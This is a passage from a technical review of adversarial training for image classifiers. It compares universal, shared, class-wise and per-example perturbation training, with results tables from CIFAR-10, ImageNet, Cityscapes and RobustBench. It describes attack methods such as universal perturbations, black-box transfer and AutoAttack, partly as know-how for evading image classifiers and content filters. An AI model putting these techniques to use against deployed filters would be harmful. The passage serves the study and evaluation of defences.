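$$\max_{\delta}\; \tfrac{1}{2}\big(A(\delta) + B(\delta)\big) \;\le\; \tfrac{1}{2}\max_{\delta} A(\delta) + \tfrac{1}{2}\max_{\delta} B(\delta)$$

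because an attacker with a separate perturbation for each half could still use the same one for both. Averaging over the groups gives $R_{2s} \le R_s$, and repeating the step gives

$$R_1 \ge R_2 \ge R_4 \ge \dots \ge R_d$$

Averaged over random batches, $R_1$ is the adversarial risk $R_{\text{adv}}$, and $R_d$ is at least the universal risk $R_{\text{uni}}$, because the attacker can use the worst universal perturbation on every batch and can usually do better by fitting a separate perturbation to each one. A single batch of easy images can still have an $R_d$ below $R_{\text{uni}}$.

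The chain is guaranteed only if the groups nest. For example, suppose eight images have scores of 0.3, 0.9, −0.3 and −0.9, with two images at each score. Images with positive scores belong to the positive class, and the attacker can shift all the scores in a group by the same amount, up to 0.5 in either direction. If each 0.3 is paired with a −0.3 and each 0.9 with a −0.9, the attacker can cause one error in each of the two pairs with small scores and none in the others, which gives 25% error. If the images are instead split by class into two groups of four, a shift of −0.5 misclassifies both images at 0.3, and a shift of +0.5 misclassifies both at −0.3. The error rises to 50% even though the groups are twice as large.

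Ordinary shuffling makes this less of a problem. A random half of a random group of $2s$ images is itself a random group of $s$ images, so the *expected* group risk falls as $s$ doubles even if the developer draws new groups each time. The chain also assumes that the attack finds the true maxima. With four steps of PGD, the training loss can fall below the universal risk it is meant to bound.

### Which images share a perturbation

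The original four scores, again with a shift of up to 0.5, have three possible pairings:

| Images that share a perturbation | Error | Cross-entropy loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 0.656 |
| (0.3, 0.9) and (−0.3, −0.9) | 50% | 0.656 |
| (0.3, −0.9) and (0.9, −0.3) | 50% | 0.509 |
| (0.3, −0.3) and (0.9, −0.9) | 25% | 0.476 |
| All four | 25% | 0.476 |

Pairs of images from the same class are as vulnerable as single images, because a shift in the same direction harms both. The pairs (0.3, −0.3) and (0.9, −0.9) are as safe as the whole set is under one shared perturbation. In the remaining pairing, each pair has one image near the boundary and one far from it. The attacker can target the near image, so the error stays at 50%, but the loss is lower because the shift makes the far image easier to classify.

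If the developer pairs images at random, the average error over the three pairings is 41.7%, between the per-example and universal values. So it matters which images are grouped together, as well as how many. In a set with ten equally common classes, two random images share a class about a tenth of the time, so random groups mostly mix classes and weaken the attack quickly. In Mummadi's CIFAR-10 experiments, groups of 64 balanced universal robustness against clean accuracy better than groups of 1 or 8. On street scenes, however, sharing perturbations left the network less robust to per-example attack.

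### What shared training costs

Sharing perturbations doesn't reduce the number of gradients. Each PGD step still runs all 128 images forward and backward through the network, and averaging the gradients within groups adds almost no computation. With four PGD steps, Mummadi and colleagues measured 189 seconds per epoch for both shared and standard adversarial training. The table also gives the length of a full run, which depends on how many epochs they used for each method.

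| Training on CIFAR-10 | Seconds per epoch | Epochs | Whole run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared or per-example, 4-step PGD | 189 | 65 | 3.4 hours |
| Bank of ten precomputed universal perturbations | 3,118 | 25 | 21.7 hours |
| Fictitious play, DeepFool-based solver | 3,840 | 45 | 48.0 hours |

Shared training is therefore about 16 times as fast per epoch as the bank and 20 times as fast as this version of fictitious play. Both slower methods relied on the DeepFool-based solver, so a faster universal attack would narrow the gap.

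Benz and colleagues nevertheless describe shared training as 20 times slower than "normal training". Much of the apparent conflict arises because Mummadi's team compared their method with other defences, whereas Benz's team compared shared training with training that involves no attack. Counting passes, shared training should be five or six times slower than ordinary training, which takes one pass per batch. Four PGD steps and a weight update take five passes, or six if the loss also includes the clean images.

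A factor of 20 would require about 19 PGD steps, and Benz and colleagues give no timing to support it. They are still right that the simultaneous version of universal training, which takes one pass per batch, is much faster than shared training.

### One universal perturbation hurts classes unequally

Benz's team computed a universal perturbation with $\varepsilon = 8$ against an ordinary ResNet-18 and measured its effect on each class. On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell on every class except birds. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of small photographs, accuracy stayed high on many classes but collapsed on others.

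One would expect this if a universal perturbation resembles one class so strongly that it overrides the image's own features. A pattern that makes a network classify a truck as a bird does little to make it misclassify a photograph of a bird. In universal adversarial training, the network then learns little robustness from images of that class, because the perturbation may even make them easier to classify.

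When Benz and colleagues computed a separate perturbation for each true class, accuracy on every CIFAR-10 class fell to around 10% or lower. The unevenness doesn't always disappear with separate perturbations, however. Gupta and colleagues had earlier attacked ImageNet networks with one perturbation per class, computed directly from the weights. They dropped the network's activation functions, which turned it into a single linear map with one row of weights $u_j$ per class, and used

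$$\delta_j = \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\Big(\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k \ne j} u_k - u_j\Big)$$

for images of class $j$ out of $K$ classes. This lowers the score of class $j$ relative to the average of the others. It fooled VGG-16 on 46% of images overall, but on fewer than 20% of images in 77 classes and more than 80% in 37 classes. Fooling rates for the same class differed by only 11 percentage points on average between VGG-16 and ResNet-18, so some classes seem to be inherently harder to attack. The linear shortcut is a crude attack, though, and an optimised one might succeed on the resistant classes too.

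Attackers can sometimes use class-wise perturbations in practice, although Benz and colleagues say they can't because they don't know the true class at test time. Gupta and colleagues give the example of someone who uploads an indecent image, knows what it shows, and wants to keep a filter from recognising it. An attacker can also add the perturbation for one class to every image, to stop the network from ever predicting that class.

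### Training with one perturbation per class

Class-wise universal training modifies the simultaneous version of universal training. It keeps one perturbation $\nu_c$ for each class $c$ throughout training and adds it to every image in the batch whose true class is $c$. As before, a single pass gives the gradients for the weights and all the perturbations, and the developer updates both at once. The perturbations take little extra memory for CIFAR-10 (10 × 3,072 numbers), but 1,000 ImageNet classes at 224 by 224 pixels would require about 150 million numbers, so the method becomes less convenient as the number of classes grows.

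The class-wise risk fits into the earlier ordering:

$$R_{\text{uni}} \;\le\; \sum_c \Pr(y = c)\, \max_{\delta \in S} \mathbb{E}\big[L(w, x+\delta, y) \,\big|\, y = c\big] \;\le\; R_{\text{adv}}$$

A class-wise attacker can use the same perturbation for every class, and a per-example attacker can copy the class-wise choices. Training against class-wise perturbations therefore reduces an upper bound on the universal risk, as shared training does. The four scores show that a class-wise attack can be strong even when many images share each perturbation. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images per class, but sharing a perturbation within a class can weaken the attack less than sharing one between two images of different classes.

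In class-wise training, each perturbation depends on the true label, so the network could learn to recognise the pattern $\nu_c$ and infer the class from it. Training accuracy would then be misleading. Continually updating the perturbations to raise the loss works against this, and the networks' high accuracy on clean images suggests that they did not rely on the patterns.

### Results on three image sets

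The table gives Benz and colleagues' results in percent, with clean accuracy first and accuracy under a universal attack second. ImageNet-10 is their random selection of ten ImageNet classes. The wide network is a Wide-ResNet, a ResNet variant with more features per layer.

| Network and data | Ordinary | PGD | One universal perturbation | One per class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 94.9 / 20.9 | 83.8 / 82.6 | 93.7 / 88.5 | 93.6 / 93.0 |
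| Wide, CIFAR-10 | 96.2 / 20.2 | 86.8 / 86.1 | 94.4 / 89.8 | 94.9 / 94.8 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 76.5 / 6.6 | 56.2 / 54.7 | 69.7 / 66.8 | 70.3 / 68.2 |
| Wide, CIFAR-100 | 81.9 / 5.4 | 60.5 / 59.8 | 76.0 / 71.8 | 77.1 / 74.0 |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet-10 | 92.8 / 49.0 | not tested | 89.8 / 80.2 | 89.2 / 85.0 |
| Wide, ImageNet-10 | 97.6 / 49.6 | not tested | 89.0 / 81.3 | 91.0 / 90.4 |

Class-wise perturbations gave the highest accuracy under universal attack in all six rows. Accuracy under attack also depends on accuracy on clean images, so the two figures in each cell have to be read together. On CIFAR-10, a universal attack lowers the PGD-trained ResNet-18's accuracy by only 1.2 points, but that network still scores lower under attack than the universally trained networks because it makes far more errors on clean images.

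The evidence that class-wise training also improves clean accuracy is weaker. Clean accuracy fell slightly for ResNet-18 on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-10. If the ImageNet-10 test used the standard 50 validation images per class, the 0.6-point drop is only three images and could easily be chance. Chance is a much less likely explanation for the wide network's 9.1-point gain under attack on ImageNet-10.

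For ResNet-18, the benefit was 1.4 points on CIFAR-100, compared with 4.5 on CIFAR-10. With 100 classes, a batch of 128 has on average just over one image per class, so the update to each perturbation is noisy. This may explain the smaller benefit, but Benz's team did not test this explanation.

Class-wise training also made robustness more even across classes. On CIFAR-10, a network trained against one universal perturbation was noticeably weaker on birds, cats, deer and dogs, and training against class-wise perturbations raised accuracy on those classes considerably.

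The comparison with earlier work needs some caution. The universal attack of Benz and colleagues left an ordinary Wide-ResNet with 20.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10, whereas that of Shafahi and colleagues left a similar network with 9.2%. If the attack of Benz and colleagues is weaker, the table overstates the robustness of every method. The reimplemented universal training was also less robust than the original, so class-wise training of the wide network beats the reimplementation by 5.0 points but the original by only 3.0.

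### Per-example attacks and follow-up work

Benz and colleagues do not report the accuracy of their class-wise networks under class-wise attack, or under FGSM, PGD or any other per-example attack. The risk ordering can't be used to infer per-example accuracy, because per-example risk can be high even when class-wise risk is low. One of Shafahi and colleagues' networks scored 91.8% under universal attack but 17.2% under PGD, which is a reason to expect a large drop here too. The drop may be smaller because class-wise perturbations are a stronger attack than a single universal one, but this is a guess.

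Several later methods respond to the same imbalance between classes. *Defending Against Universal Attack via Curvature-Aware Category Adversarial Training* (Du, Zheng and colleagues, 2022) argues that a single universal perturbation includes changes irrelevant to the image's own class, and that training on these excess changes causes more errors. Its method builds a mask for each class, accumulating updates with momentum, and computes the next epoch's masks while the network trains on the current ones. This saves time, but the masks come from older weights, so the problem of lag returns. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) reports that, on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the method achieved better robustness to universal perturbations than earlier defences, with fewer training resources.

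*Class-Balanced Universal Perturbations for Adversarial Training* (Ma, Cao and colleagues, 2023) keeps a single perturbation but changes its objective. The new objective rewards the attack for spreading its errors over many predicted labels, so it can't succeed just by pushing every image into one class. Ma, Cao and colleagues report the best clean accuracy and robustness to universal perturbations among the methods they compared.

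Pan and colleagues did test against per-example attacks, but their shared perturbations were only starting points for FGSM. To choose a starting point by image features, they used a small additional network that takes the features from the main network's second-to-last layer and assigns each image to one of a fixed number of perturbations. Accuracy under AutoAttack, at the best epoch, was as follows:

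| Starting perturbation | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| One for all images | 48.7% | 26.5% | 18.1% |
| One per class | 48.8% | 26.5% | 18.3% |
| Chosen by features | 49.2% | 26.6% | 18.6% |

Grouping by features did better each time, but by at most half a point. The choice of group probably matters less here than in class-wise training because every image still gets its own FGSM step after the shared starting perturbation.

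Direct replications are rare. Sun and colleagues cite shared, universal and class-wise training, but compared their defence with other methods, including PGD fine-tuning and a fixed bank of ten universal perturbations. Xu and Singh (2024) come closest to an independent test in *Cross-Input Certified Training for Universal Perturbations*, but they measured how much universal robustness a verifier could prove and did not report accuracy under an actual attack.

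### Training on perturbations made for other images

The verifier that Xu and Singh used takes five images at a time and proves a minimum number that the network will classify correctly under any single perturbation within the budget. The average over many sets of five is a lower bound on universal accuracy for the whole test set, for the same reason that the group risk is an upper bound on the universal risk. The bound can be far too low, because an attacker can tailor a perturbation more closely to five images than to 10,000, and because the verifier can fail to find a proof even when the network is robust.

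Xu and Singh also proposed a training method, CITRUS, that exchanges perturbations between images. In a batch of five, for example, PGD finds one perturbation per image, and the network then trains on each image with the four perturbations made for the others. The method leaves out each image's own perturbation because one that harms only that image is no use to a universal attacker. To make the network's robustness provable, CITRUS surrounds each perturbed image with a small box of possible pixel values, calculates the range of outputs the box could produce, and trains on the worst case in that range.

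| Training on CIFAR-10, $\varepsilon = 8$ | Clean accuracy | Provable universal accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 87.3% | 0.0% |
| One universal perturbation | 94.3% | 0.9% |
| One perturbation per class | 94.9% | 1.5% |
| CITRUS | 63.1% | 39.9% |
| CITRUS, own perturbation included | 50.2% | 40.1% |
| SABR, a per-example method for provable robustness | 52.4% | 41.6% |

The 1.5% for class-wise training is a provable minimum, so it doesn't contradict the 94.8% that Benz and colleagues measured under attack. The true universal accuracy of such a network could lie anywhere between the provable minimum and the accuracy under the strongest attack tried so far, which is a very wide range here. The clean accuracies for both universal methods match the originally published figures to one decimal place, so it is unclear whether Xu and Singh retrained these networks.

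The two versions of CITRUS differ only in whether training includes an image's own perturbation. Including it lowered clean accuracy by 12.9 points and raised provable universal accuracy by only 0.2 points. The loss from that perturbation dominated training because it was much larger than the other four losses combined. CITRUS is slow because the number of pairings grows with the square of the batch size. Training on CIFAR-10 took nearly 20 hours, compared with about four for SABR on the same hardware.

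## How much robustness does each kind of training give against each attack?

Universal training protects a network very well against universal perturbations but only slightly against per-example ones. PGD training protects against both but lowers clean accuracy more. The fullest comparison comes from Shafahi and colleagues, who ran four attacks with $\varepsilon = 8$ on five Wide-ResNets trained on CIFAR-10. R-FGSM is FGSM preceded by a random step. The table gives accuracy in percent.

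| Training | Clean | Universal attack | FGSM | R-FGSM | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2 | 9.2 | 13.3 | 7.3 | 0.0 |
| FGSM | 91.4 | 51.0 | 95.2 | 90.2 | 0.0 |
| R-FGSM | not given | 57.0 | 97.5 | 96.1 | 0.0 |
| PGD, 7 steps | 87.3 | 86.1 | 56.2 | 67.2 | 45.8 |
| Universal | 93.5 | 91.8 | 37.3 | 48.6 | 17.2 |

Under universal attack, the universally trained network is 5.7 points more accurate than the PGD-trained one because its clean accuracy is higher. A universal perturbation lowers accuracy by about 1.2 points for the PGD-trained network and 1.7 for the universally trained one, so the two are about equally robust to it. Each method was run only once, so the half-point difference between these drops is too small to interpret.

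Under 20-step PGD, the order reverses. The PGD-trained network keeps a little over half of its clean accuracy, while the universally trained network keeps less than a fifth.

Even 17.2% is more than one might expect from a network that never trained on a perturbation tailored to an image. FGSM training takes the same two passes per batch and scores 0.0%. But this partial robustness depends heavily on the rule for updating the universal perturbation. When Shafahi's team used Adam, a common optimiser, instead of the sign rule, the network reached 94.3% on clean images and 91.6% under universal attack, almost the same as before, but only 2.6% under PGD. Two networks with nearly equal universal robustness can therefore differ greatly in per-example robustness. The sign rule may give more per-example robustness because it changes the perturbation more abruptly, which exposes the network to a greater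 variety of patterns.

### Attacks computed on another network

Shafahi's team also tested black-box attacks, in which the attacker runs 20-step PGD on one network and uses the resulting images against another. Each row is the network the attacker used to compute the perturbations, and each column is a network they attacked. Figures are again accuracy in percent.

| Perturbations computed on | Ordinary | FGSM | R-FGSM | PGD | Universal |
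|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | – | 53.9 | 71.5 | 84.1 | 90.0 |
| FGSM | 34.1 | – | 16.0 | 86.3 | 90.8 |
| R-FGSM | 64.9 | 14.1 | – | 86.3 | 91.0 |
| PGD | 77.4 | 69.6 | 71.7 | – | 70.4 |
| Universal | 22.0 | 22.7 | 20.3 | 76.3 | – |

The universally trained network does much better here than under white-box PGD. Perturbations from the three networks without real robustness lower its accuracy by only about three points, while those from the PGD-trained network lower it much further, to 70.4%. The table omits attacks that use a separate copy of the target, trained in the same way. These would probably be worse, since Mądry's team found that such a copy gave a much stronger attack than a network trained on clean images.

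The universally trained network is the best source of perturbations for an attacker. Its perturbations leave the other four networks with an average accuracy of about 35%, compared with 75% for perturbations from the ordinary network and 72% for those from the PGD-trained one. Shafahi and colleagues point out that attackers could strengthen a black-box attack by first making their own network universally robust.

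They don't explain why this works, but their images suggest a reason. With a large budget of 30, per-example perturbations computed on the universally trained network often made an image look like another class. Such features should affect many networks, whereas the faint patterns that fool an ordinary network may affect only that network. Perturbations from PGD-trained networks probably contain such features too, but at $\varepsilon = 8$ they fail to fool even the network they were computed on for nearly half the images.

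### ImageNet

On ImageNet, universal training with $\varepsilon = 10$ raised AlexNet's accuracy under universal attack from 3.9% to 42.0%. Top-5 accuracy counts an answer as correct if the true class is among the network's five highest-scoring classes. It rose from 9.4% to 65.8% under attack and fell from 79.0% to 72.7% on clean images.

On the ordinary measure, the attack still lowers the trained AlexNet's accuracy by 7.5 points, compared with 1.7 for the CIFAR-10 network. The larger budget, the thousand classes and the older architecture could all contribute to the difference. Shafahi's team had no PGD-trained network to compare on ImageNet, so these figures show that universal training works there but not whether it works better or worse than per-example training.

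### Street scenes at equal clean performance

CIFAR-10 comparisons mix robustness with clean accuracy because the networks don't perform equally well on clean images. In an experiment on Cityscapes, Mummadi and colleagues avoided this by choosing settings that gave per-example and shared training almost the same clean performance. Cityscapes is a collection of street scenes in which the network must label every pixel as road, car, pedestrian and so on.

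The performance measure is intersection over union, averaged over classes. If a network marks 100 pixels as road, the true road covers 120, and 80 pixels are in both, the score for road is 80/(100 + 120 − 80), or 57%. The undefended network scored 49.3%, and both defended networks scored about 45%.

The main attack was targeted. It tried to make the network output the labels of one fixed street scene, whatever was actually in the image, and it succeeded if the output matched that scene on more than 95% of pixels on average. The team then searched for the smallest perturbation that succeeded, so a larger number means a more robust network:

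| Smallest successful perturbation | Undefended | Per-example training | Shared training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal, targeted | 19.9 | 62.5 | 111.7 |
| Universal, any error | 8.5 | 25 | 47.8 |
| Per-example, targeted | about 3 | 11 | 5.9 |

Compared with per-example training, shared training nearly doubled the size of the universal perturbation that the attacker needed and roughly halved the size of the per-example perturbation needed. Both defended networks were more robust than the undefended one against every attack in the table.

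The per-example network trained with a budget of 8 and gave half the weight to perturbed images. The shared network trained with a budget of 30, gave perturbed images 70% of the weight, and applied the same perturbation to all five images in a batch. The experiment therefore compares the methods at a similar loss of clean performance, and it can't separate the effect of sharing from that of the larger budget. Sharing may help because it allows training with such a large budget without losing too much clean performance.

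The numbers are upper bounds, since a better attack might succeed with a smaller perturbation. The tests of universal perturbations also used only 16 images. At a perturbation of 111.7, which is 44% of the pixel scale, the target scene is plainly visible and dominates the original image.

### Adding and erasing structure

Mummadi's team explained the trade-off by what each attacker can do to an image. As noted earlier, per-example perturbations can add patterns and erase existing ones, while universal perturbations can mostly only add. Two neighbouring pixels show why. Suppose the attacker adds (−8, +8) to them:

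| Original pixels | After the attack | Contrast before | Contrast after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 138, 122 (edge, brighter on the left) | 130, 130 | 16 | 0 |
| 122, 138 (edge, brighter on the right) | 114, 146 | 16 | 32 |
| 130, 130 (no edge) | 122, 138 | 0 | 16 |

A per-example attacker can see which way each edge runs and choose the perturbation's signs to remove it. A universal attacker must choose the signs in advance, so the same perturbation erases some edges, strengthens others and creates new ones where the image was flat.

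Shared perturbations are in between. If five images all have an edge at the same place, and each edge is equally likely to be brighter on either side, one perturbation can erase all five only if the same side is brighter in every image, which happens one time in 16. A perturbation shared by many images therefore has to rely on adding patterns, even though the attacker knows all the images. Training on such perturbations teaches the network to ignore added patterns but gives it little practice with erased ones.

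This account also fits the CIFAR-10 table. PGD training includes both kinds of change and protects to some extent against both, while universal training protects mainly against added patterns. But there is little direct evidence for the account, because the team illustrated the difference on a single street scene and did not measure how much structure each attack added or removed. The account also does not explain why two ways of updating a universal perturbation led to 17.2% and 2.6% accuracy under PGD.

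Shafahi and colleagues found that universal perturbations on defended networks had little geometric structure, while Mummadi and colleagues found that they became smoother and sometimes resembled objects. This apparent disagreement may come from perturbation size. Shafahi's perturbations stayed within 8 or 10 and mostly failed, but Mummadi's were large enough to cause errors on at least 75% of images. On the 200-class subset of ImageNet, Mummadi's team also found that successful universal perturbations spread the errors over many labels on defended networks, unlike on the undefended network.

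### Why did one team find no robustness?

As mentioned earlier, Pérolat and colleagues found that half-and-half adversarial training gave no robustness to universal perturbations on CIFAR-10. Shafahi's and Mummadi's teams, both publishing within about three months, found per-example training effective against them. Their experiments differed in several ways:

| | Pérolat | Shafahi | Mummadi |
|---|---|---|---|
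| Network | similar to VGG | Wide-ResNet | ResNet-20 |
| Training budget | not stated | 8 | 2 to 26 |
| Weight on clean images | half | none | 10% to 70% |
| Size of universal attack | 16 | 8 | smallest that causes 75% error |
| Image gradients per attack | 2,000,000 | about 51,000 | 3,200 |

The most obvious difference is the size of the attack. Pérolat's team followed the training procedure of Mądry and colleagues, who used a budget of 8 on CIFAR-10. If Pérolat's team kept that budget, their attack used perturbations twice as large as any the network had trained on, and the ordering of risks gives no guarantee for attacks that large.

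If they trained with a budget of 16 instead, some robustness should have remained. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) gives the accuracy of PGD-trained ResNet-18 variants on CIFAR-10 under strong per-example attacks at several budgets. Accuracy was 47.0% at a budget of 8, 33.3% at 12, 22.3% at 16 and 11.5% at 32, compared with 10% for guessing. A universal attack can't lower accuracy more than the best per-example attack of the same size, so a similar network should be at least about 22% accurate under universal perturbations of size 16, and probably much more.

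A mismatch between the training and attack budgets doesn't fully explain the result either. When Mummadi's team trained with half the weight on clean images and a budget of 8, the attacker needed a universal perturbation of size 42 to cause errors on 75% of images. With a training budget of only 2, the attacker still needed size 31, compared with 15 for the undefended network. These networks resisted universal perturbations much larger than their training budgets, so a perturbation of size 16 should have left more than a quarter of the images correctly classified.

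Differences in attack strength may explain part of the remaining disagreement. Pérolat's attack took 20,000 steps on batches of 100 images, while Mummadi's took 200 steps on batches of 16 for each perturbation size, so Pérolat's used 625 times as many image gradients. Pérolat's attack also averaged the signs of the gradients of individual images, which stops a few images from dominating, much as a cap on the loss does. Mummadi's figures could therefore overstate robustness. However, Mummadi's team also attacked its networks with the older DeepFool-based solver at size 20, and per-example training again did better than the bank of precomputed perturbations.

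PGD training clearly gives strong robustness to universal perturbations of the size used in training, as several teams have found. It is less certain how far the protection extends beyond that size. An easy way to find out would be to run Pérolat's long attack at size 16 on a publicly available PGD-trained network.

### Weak attacks inflate scores

If an attack fails, the network may be robust or the attack may be poor, as FGSM is against the FGSM-trained network.

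An attack can fail because the gradient almost vanishes. Suppose a network gives an image scores of 5 for the true class, 0 for the next class and −5 for a third. The true class then has a probability of 0.993, and the gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to its score has magnitude $1 - p = 0.0067$. Multiplying all three scores by 10 leaves the label unchanged but reduces this magnitude to about $2 \times 10^{-22}$, and rounding errors can exceed a gradient that small. An attack that follows this gradient may then stop working, even though the network is no more robust.

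A loss based on ratios avoids the problem. The difference-of-logits ratio, in its simplest form, is

$$\mathrm{DLR} = -\frac{z_y - \max_{i \ne y} z_i}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}$$

where $z_y$ is the score of the true class and $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the highest and third-highest scores. In the example it equals −5/10 = −0.5, and it still equals −0.5 after the scores grow tenfold.

AutoAttack combines four per-example attacks that fail in different circumstances. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size. One raises the cross-entropy loss, and the other uses a form of DLR to push the image towards chosen wrong classes. The third, FAB, searches for the smallest change that crosses a decision boundary, as DeepFool does. The fourth, Square, changes square patches at random and keeps the changes that help, so it needs no gradients. An image counts as correct only if the model still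 classifies it correctly under all four attacks. The evaluator has no settings to tune, which makes scores from different teams easier to compare. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) describes AutoAttack as still the standard tool in September 2026.

*Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) shows how much the choice of attack can matter. It tested a face-recognition network trained with MID, a method meant to protect the privacy of training data, on 1,024 images with a budget of about 8:

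| Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 95.0% |
| Square | 88.8% |
| FAB | 16.9% |
| PGD with cross-entropy | 0.9% |
| PGD with DLR | 0.9% |
| All four | 0.0% |

If Square were the only attack used, the network would look very robust. It classified about nine images correctly under each form of PGD, but it classified no image correctly under all the attacks.

AutoAttack changes the measured accuracy much less for networks trained on a strong attack. Shafahi's PGD-trained network was 45.8% accurate under 20-step PGD, and the public network from Mądry's team, which has nearly the same clean accuracy, was 44.0% accurate under AutoAttack.

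Universal attacks have no equally accepted standard, so published universal scores depend more on each team's own attack. Shafahi's team tested two attacks on ordinary networks. The older DeepFool-based solver reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 20.0%, and the team's own method reduced it to 13.9%. On MNIST, with a budget of 76.5, the figures were 24.9% and 5.7%. The universally trained CIFAR-10 network was 93.3% accurate under the older solver, which would have made the attack look almost harmless. The team's own attack lowered this to 91.8%, and a stronger one might lower it further.

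### Per-example robustness in 2026

RobustBench is a public leaderboard that ranks defended networks by their accuracy under AutoAttack, or under a stronger attack if someone has found one. These are some of its CIFAR-10 entries at $\varepsilon = 8$, as of April 2026:

| Training or defence | Clean | AutoAttack | Lowest known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 94.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Free adversarial training | 86.1% | 41.5% | 41.5% |
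| Fast adversarial training | 83.3% | 43.2% | 43.2% |
| PGD training, Mądry and colleagues | 87.1% | 44.0% | 44.0% |
| Large network with 300 million synthetic images | 93.7% | 73.7% | 73.7% |
| MeanSparse, added to a version of that network | 93.6% | 75.3% | 73.1% |
| Stable neural ODE | 93.7% | 71.3% | 64.2% |
| k-winners-take-all | 79.3% | 18.5% | 7.4% |

The leading network, from 2024, withstands per-example attack on nearly 30% more of the test images than the PGD-trained network of Mądry's team. It has 94 layers and was trained on 300 million artificially generated images, so the gain reflects more data and computation as well as better training. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still listed it first in June 2026. The ten highest entries all date from 2023 or 2024, which could mean that progress has slowed or that fewer teams now submit to the leaderboard.

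The last three rows of the table show that AutoAttack can also overestimate robustness. MeanSparse suppresses small variations in a network's features, which interferes with the gradient. Attackers avoided this problem by running the real network forwards and using a smooth approximation to compute gradients. Perturbations transferred from the network that the neural ODE defence was built on lowered the defence's accuracy by a further 7.1 points. A good evaluation therefore uses AutoAttack and then attacks designed for the particular defence.

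This also explains a small disagreement about which network is best. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) names the MeanSparse network as the most robust based on its AutoAttack score of 75.3%. The leaderboard ranks it second because a stronger attack lowers its score to 73.1%.

Most defended networks score well below the leader. Bunzel calculated average AutoAttack accuracies of 53.4% over 98 CIFAR-10 entries, 32.1% on CIFAR-100, and 46.7% on ImageNet, where the budget was only 4. The best CIFAR-100 network on RobustBench reaches 42.7%, with a clean accuracy of 75.2%.

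These leaderboard scores are for per-example attacks, but if 73.7% is close to the leading CIFAR-10 network's true worst-case accuracy, its accuracy under any universal perturbation of size 8 can't be much lower. It is probably much closer to the clean accuracy of 93.7%, because the older PGD-trained network lost only 1.2 points to a universal attack. If so, the best per-example training now roughly matches Shafahi's universal training against universal perturbations and gives far more robustness against per-example ones. This is not a like-for-like comparison, because universal training might also benefit from synthetic images.

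### Vision-language models, medical imaging and radio

Recent work in other fields rarely tests the same network against both universal and per-example attacks. *X-Transfer Attacks* (2025) tests universal perturbations on CLIP, a model that matches images with text and whose image encoder is used in many vision-language models. The attacker computes one perturbation on a collection of other encoders, without access to the target.

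Universal perturbations with a limit on each pixel were less effective against adversarially trained CLIP encoders than universal patches, which replace part of the image, or universal perturbations kept small in Euclidean length. The latter two may have done better partly because they were stronger, since the attack penalised their size without strictly limiting it. Still, the result fits the general rule that robustness under one kind of budget need not carry over to another.

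*Adversarial robustness of a U-Net-based model observer for CT protocol optimization* (2026) tests a network that finds faint objects in CT scans of a phantom, an artificial test object. One-step attacks caused misclassification rates of up to 75%. After adversarial training with continually regenerated attacks, stronger optimisation-based attacks succeeded in 7% of cases, or 13% when training also covered the objects' locations, with no loss of performance on the task. These attacks were all per-example, while the retraining experiments on retinal scans and chest X-rays described earlier used only universal attacks, so neither shows how robustness to the two kinds of attack compares in medicine.

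The evidence for radio receivers has a similar gap. In *A Neural Rejection System Against Universal Adversarial Perturbations in Radio Signal Classification*, Zhang, Lambotharan and colleagues (2025) defended a network that identifies how a signal encodes its data. They added a second classifier that rejects signals it can't assign to any class with enough confidence. The attacker knew the whole system and had to find a universal perturbation that produced wrong labels without triggering a rejection. When the perturbation was as powerful as the background noise, or about a tenth as powerful as the signal, the defended system was almost 20 percentage points more accurate than the undefended network, but it also rejected 10% of the clean signals it would have classified correctly.

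That defence does not use adversarial training, so it can't show whether training on universal perturbations would have done better. *A JiT-Based Denoising Defense Method Against Adversarial Examples* (2026) reports that adversarial training is still widely used for radio signals, but that most versions generalise poorly to attacks the network was not trained on.

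## What does each kind of training cost in clean accuracy?

On CIFAR-10, Shafahi's universal training lowered clean accuracy by 1.7 points, while PGD training lowered it by 7.9. Every training method has settings that trade clean accuracy for robustness, so comparing two networks can't show how much of this difference comes from the method itself.

### Comparing curves instead of single networks

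A fairer approach is to train many networks with each method and plot each network by its clean accuracy and robustness. One network dominates another if it is at least as good on both measures and better on at least one. A method's trade-off curve, or Pareto front, consists of the networks that no other network from the same method dominates. One curve dominates another if it gives more robustness at every clean accuracy that both methods reach.

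Mummadi and colleagues plotted such curves for per-example training and for shared training, which gives each group of images one perturbation. They fine-tuned a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 with 108 combinations of settings: nine training budgets $\varepsilon$ from 2 to 26, four values of $\sigma$ (the weight on perturbed images) from 0.3 to 0.9, and three group sizes, 1 (per-example training), 8 and 64.

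Robustness here is the size of the smallest universal perturbation that caused at least 75% error, so larger is better. A binary search tried ten sizes for each network, finding this value to within about 0.25 on the pixel scale. The attack used 5,000 validation images to compute perturbations and 512 test images to count errors. Before fine-tuning, the undefended network had 93.25% clean accuracy and a robustness of 14.9.

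With $\varepsilon = 8$ and $\sigma = 0.5$, per-example training gave 85.4% clean accuracy and a robustness of 42.3, while groups of 64 gave 92.0% and 29.9. But groups of 64 with $\varepsilon = 22$ gave 86.7% and 47.3, better than the per-example network on both measures, which a comparison at equal $\varepsilon$ would not have shown.

### Results on CIFAR-10

The table gives the highest robustness that any setting achieved while keeping clean accuracy at or above a given level.

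| Clean accuracy at least | Per-example | Groups of 8 | Groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 92% | 28.1 | 26.9 | 29.6 |
| 90% | 33.6 | 36.6 | 39.1 |
| 88% | 42.1 | 44.1 | 44.1 |
| 85% | 46.1 | 45.1 | 51.1 |
| 80% | 54.5 | 53.5 | 54.0 |

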